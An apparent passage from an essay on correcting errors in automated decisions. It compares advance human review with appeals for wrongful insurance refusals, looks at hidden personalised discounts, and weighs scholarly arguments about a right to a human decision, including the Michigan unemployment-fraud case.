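A firm can correct wrongful refusals by reviewing refusals before issuing them or by waiting for people to appeal. Suppose its software proposes 1,000 refusals, 200 of them wrong. A review takes 12 minutes, an appeal takes an hour, and either one corrects 80% of the wrongful refusals it covers. The table compares three invented cases.

| What happens | Staff time | Wrongful refusals corrected | Wrongful refusals left |
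|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews all 1,000 first | 200 hours | 160 | 40 |
| A tenth of patients appeal, whether or not the refusal was wrong | 100 hours | 16 | 184 |
| Half of the wrongly refused patients appeal, and nobody else does | 100 hours | 80 | 120 |

Relying on appeals halves staff time but leaves three to almost five times as many wrongful refusals in place. In the last case, 80 out of 100 appeals succeed, but most wrongly refused patients remain refused.

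The saving in staff time disappears once more than 200 patients appeal. If AI tools made appeals that common, an insurer might find it cheaper to check refusals in advance. At present, it can also gain from refusals that nobody challenges, so appeals look even cheaper in its own accounts than in the table.

Reviewing decisions in advance delays every answer, including correct refusals. That delay may be short. In 2025, the largest Medicare Advantage and marketplace insurers took a median of about one day to answer a standard request, according to KFF. But insurers approve most requests, many automatically, so the median is a poor guide to how long people wait when someone has to examine the file. A patient who must appeal waits for the refusal and then for the appeal decision, and may be in pain the whole time.

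If the software is very accurate, checking everything in advance is harder to justify. With only 10 wrongful refusals in 1,000, reviewers would spend 200 hours to correct eight of them. Appeals could be a reasonable alternative for decisions a firm can easily reverse, such as a late fee, if it refunds the money promptly. They are a poor substitute when a patient might miss an operation.

Appeals can also correct mistakes that an earlier review would miss, because the patient may know something that is not in the file. An insurer could get this information sooner by telling the patient and her doctor what is missing before refusing the request. For the back scan, it could ask about the other four weeks of therapy and allow a few days for a reply. If none arrives, a person should still look at the request, since the message may have gone to an old address.

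### When the harm is an offer nobody saw

A visitor to a shop gets no decision letter to appeal and may not know that anything went wrong. For example, if the shop offers a discount only to customers it expects to lose, a loyal customer pays full price and never learns that others paid less.

The usual remedy is a setting, such as the option to turn off profiling that very large marketplaces must offer in the EU. Customers can change it quickly without an employee's help, which suits a decision that the software makes again on every visit. But the change affects only future recommendations and doesn't refund a customer who has already overpaid. People also have little reason to look for a setting if they don't know what they are missing, and a list ranked by popularity may suit them worse than a personalized one.

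The shop can make such settings more useful by placing them next to the recommendations, explaining why an item appears, and letting visitors delete wrong guesses about their interests. For example, someone who once bought a gift for a friend's baby is helped more by removing that purchase from their history than by an apology from customer service.

Complaints reveal even less about recommendations than appeals do about refusals, so the shop has to look for the harm itself. It could show a random 1% of visitors a list that ignores profit and advertising, then compare what they and other visitors pay for similar products. An outside auditor could create accounts with different shopping histories and record which offers each one receives. Either test could uncover a hidden discount that customers wouldn't have known to complain about.

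### Is there a right to a human decision?

Some people argue that anyone subject to an important decision should be able to have a person make it, even if software is just as accurate. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction* defends this right as a protection against biased, arbitrary and unaccountable decisions. It also argues that leaving important decisions to machines can dehumanize people and harm their dignity.

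Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. They argue that software tends to favor what a firm can put into numbers, which changes the decision itself. An insurer might count a patient's therapy sessions but overlook her explanation that she stopped because the exercises made the pain worse. However, Solove and Matsumi acknowledge that people often review an algorithm's output poorly.

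Huq considers four possible grounds for a right to a human decision: accuracy, the person's chance to take part and give reasons, individual treatment, and wider effects on society. He concludes that none of them supports a general right. He points out that a human reviewer can introduce errors as well as correct them. After the US Supreme Court gave judges more discretion in 2005 by making federal sentencing guidelines advisory, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply.

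Huq also finds the argument from dignity unpersuasive. A welfare applicant may find explaining her life to a hurried official more humiliating than filling in a form that a machine reads. The chance to supply missing facts is a better reason for human review, as Catherine Taylor's case shows, but Huq thinks the extra review may cause more errors than it prevents.

Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which requires more than accurate confidence scores. The software should also avoid relying on flawed data, perform as well as other software in its field, and respect privacy, equality and fair procedure. He would keep machines away from decisions that need ethical judgment or have no good measure of the right outcome.

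The Psyche essay *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* recommends mandatory audits over individual appeals. People with money and education are more likely to appeal, so appeals may correct the errors in their cases and leave everyone else's in place. The essay describes software Michigan used to detect fraud in unemployment claims, which flagged 40,195 claims between 2013 and 2015. An investigation later found that about 85% of the flags were false. The state had collected large penalties from these cases, so it had little financial reason to look for errors.

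The Michigan case also offers some support for human review. When employees worked with the software, about 44% of their fraud findings were false, a rate the essay compares to flipping a coin. Even so, if that rate had applied to all 40,195 claims, about 16,500 fewer people would have faced a false accusation. The employees may have handled different kinds of claims, so the real benefit could have been smaller.

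Huq's argument also needs some adjustment for insurers, because he wrote about governments. An insurer profits from refusing claims and chooses its own software, so an audit would protect patients only if an independent auditor carried it out and could order changes. Software has also improved since 2020, and a language model can now read a patient's letter and respond to an argument it has not seen before. This weakens the claim that only a person can do so, but the insurer still has a conflict of interest.

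Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees that the right in Article 22 has failed, whether its purpose is accuracy or dignity. He still proposes involving people before, after and above the loop, so that they can shape and contest automated decisions as well as approve individual cases.

Audits and appeals correct different mistakes. Even if an audit had shown that the background check used on Taylor was right 99% of the time, she would still have had no housing assistance. An appeal could have restored it without revealing who else had failed the check by mistake. The case for a human decision is strongest when the person has new facts and the reviewer has the power to act on them, and much weaker when the reviewer would only repeat the software's calculation on the same file.
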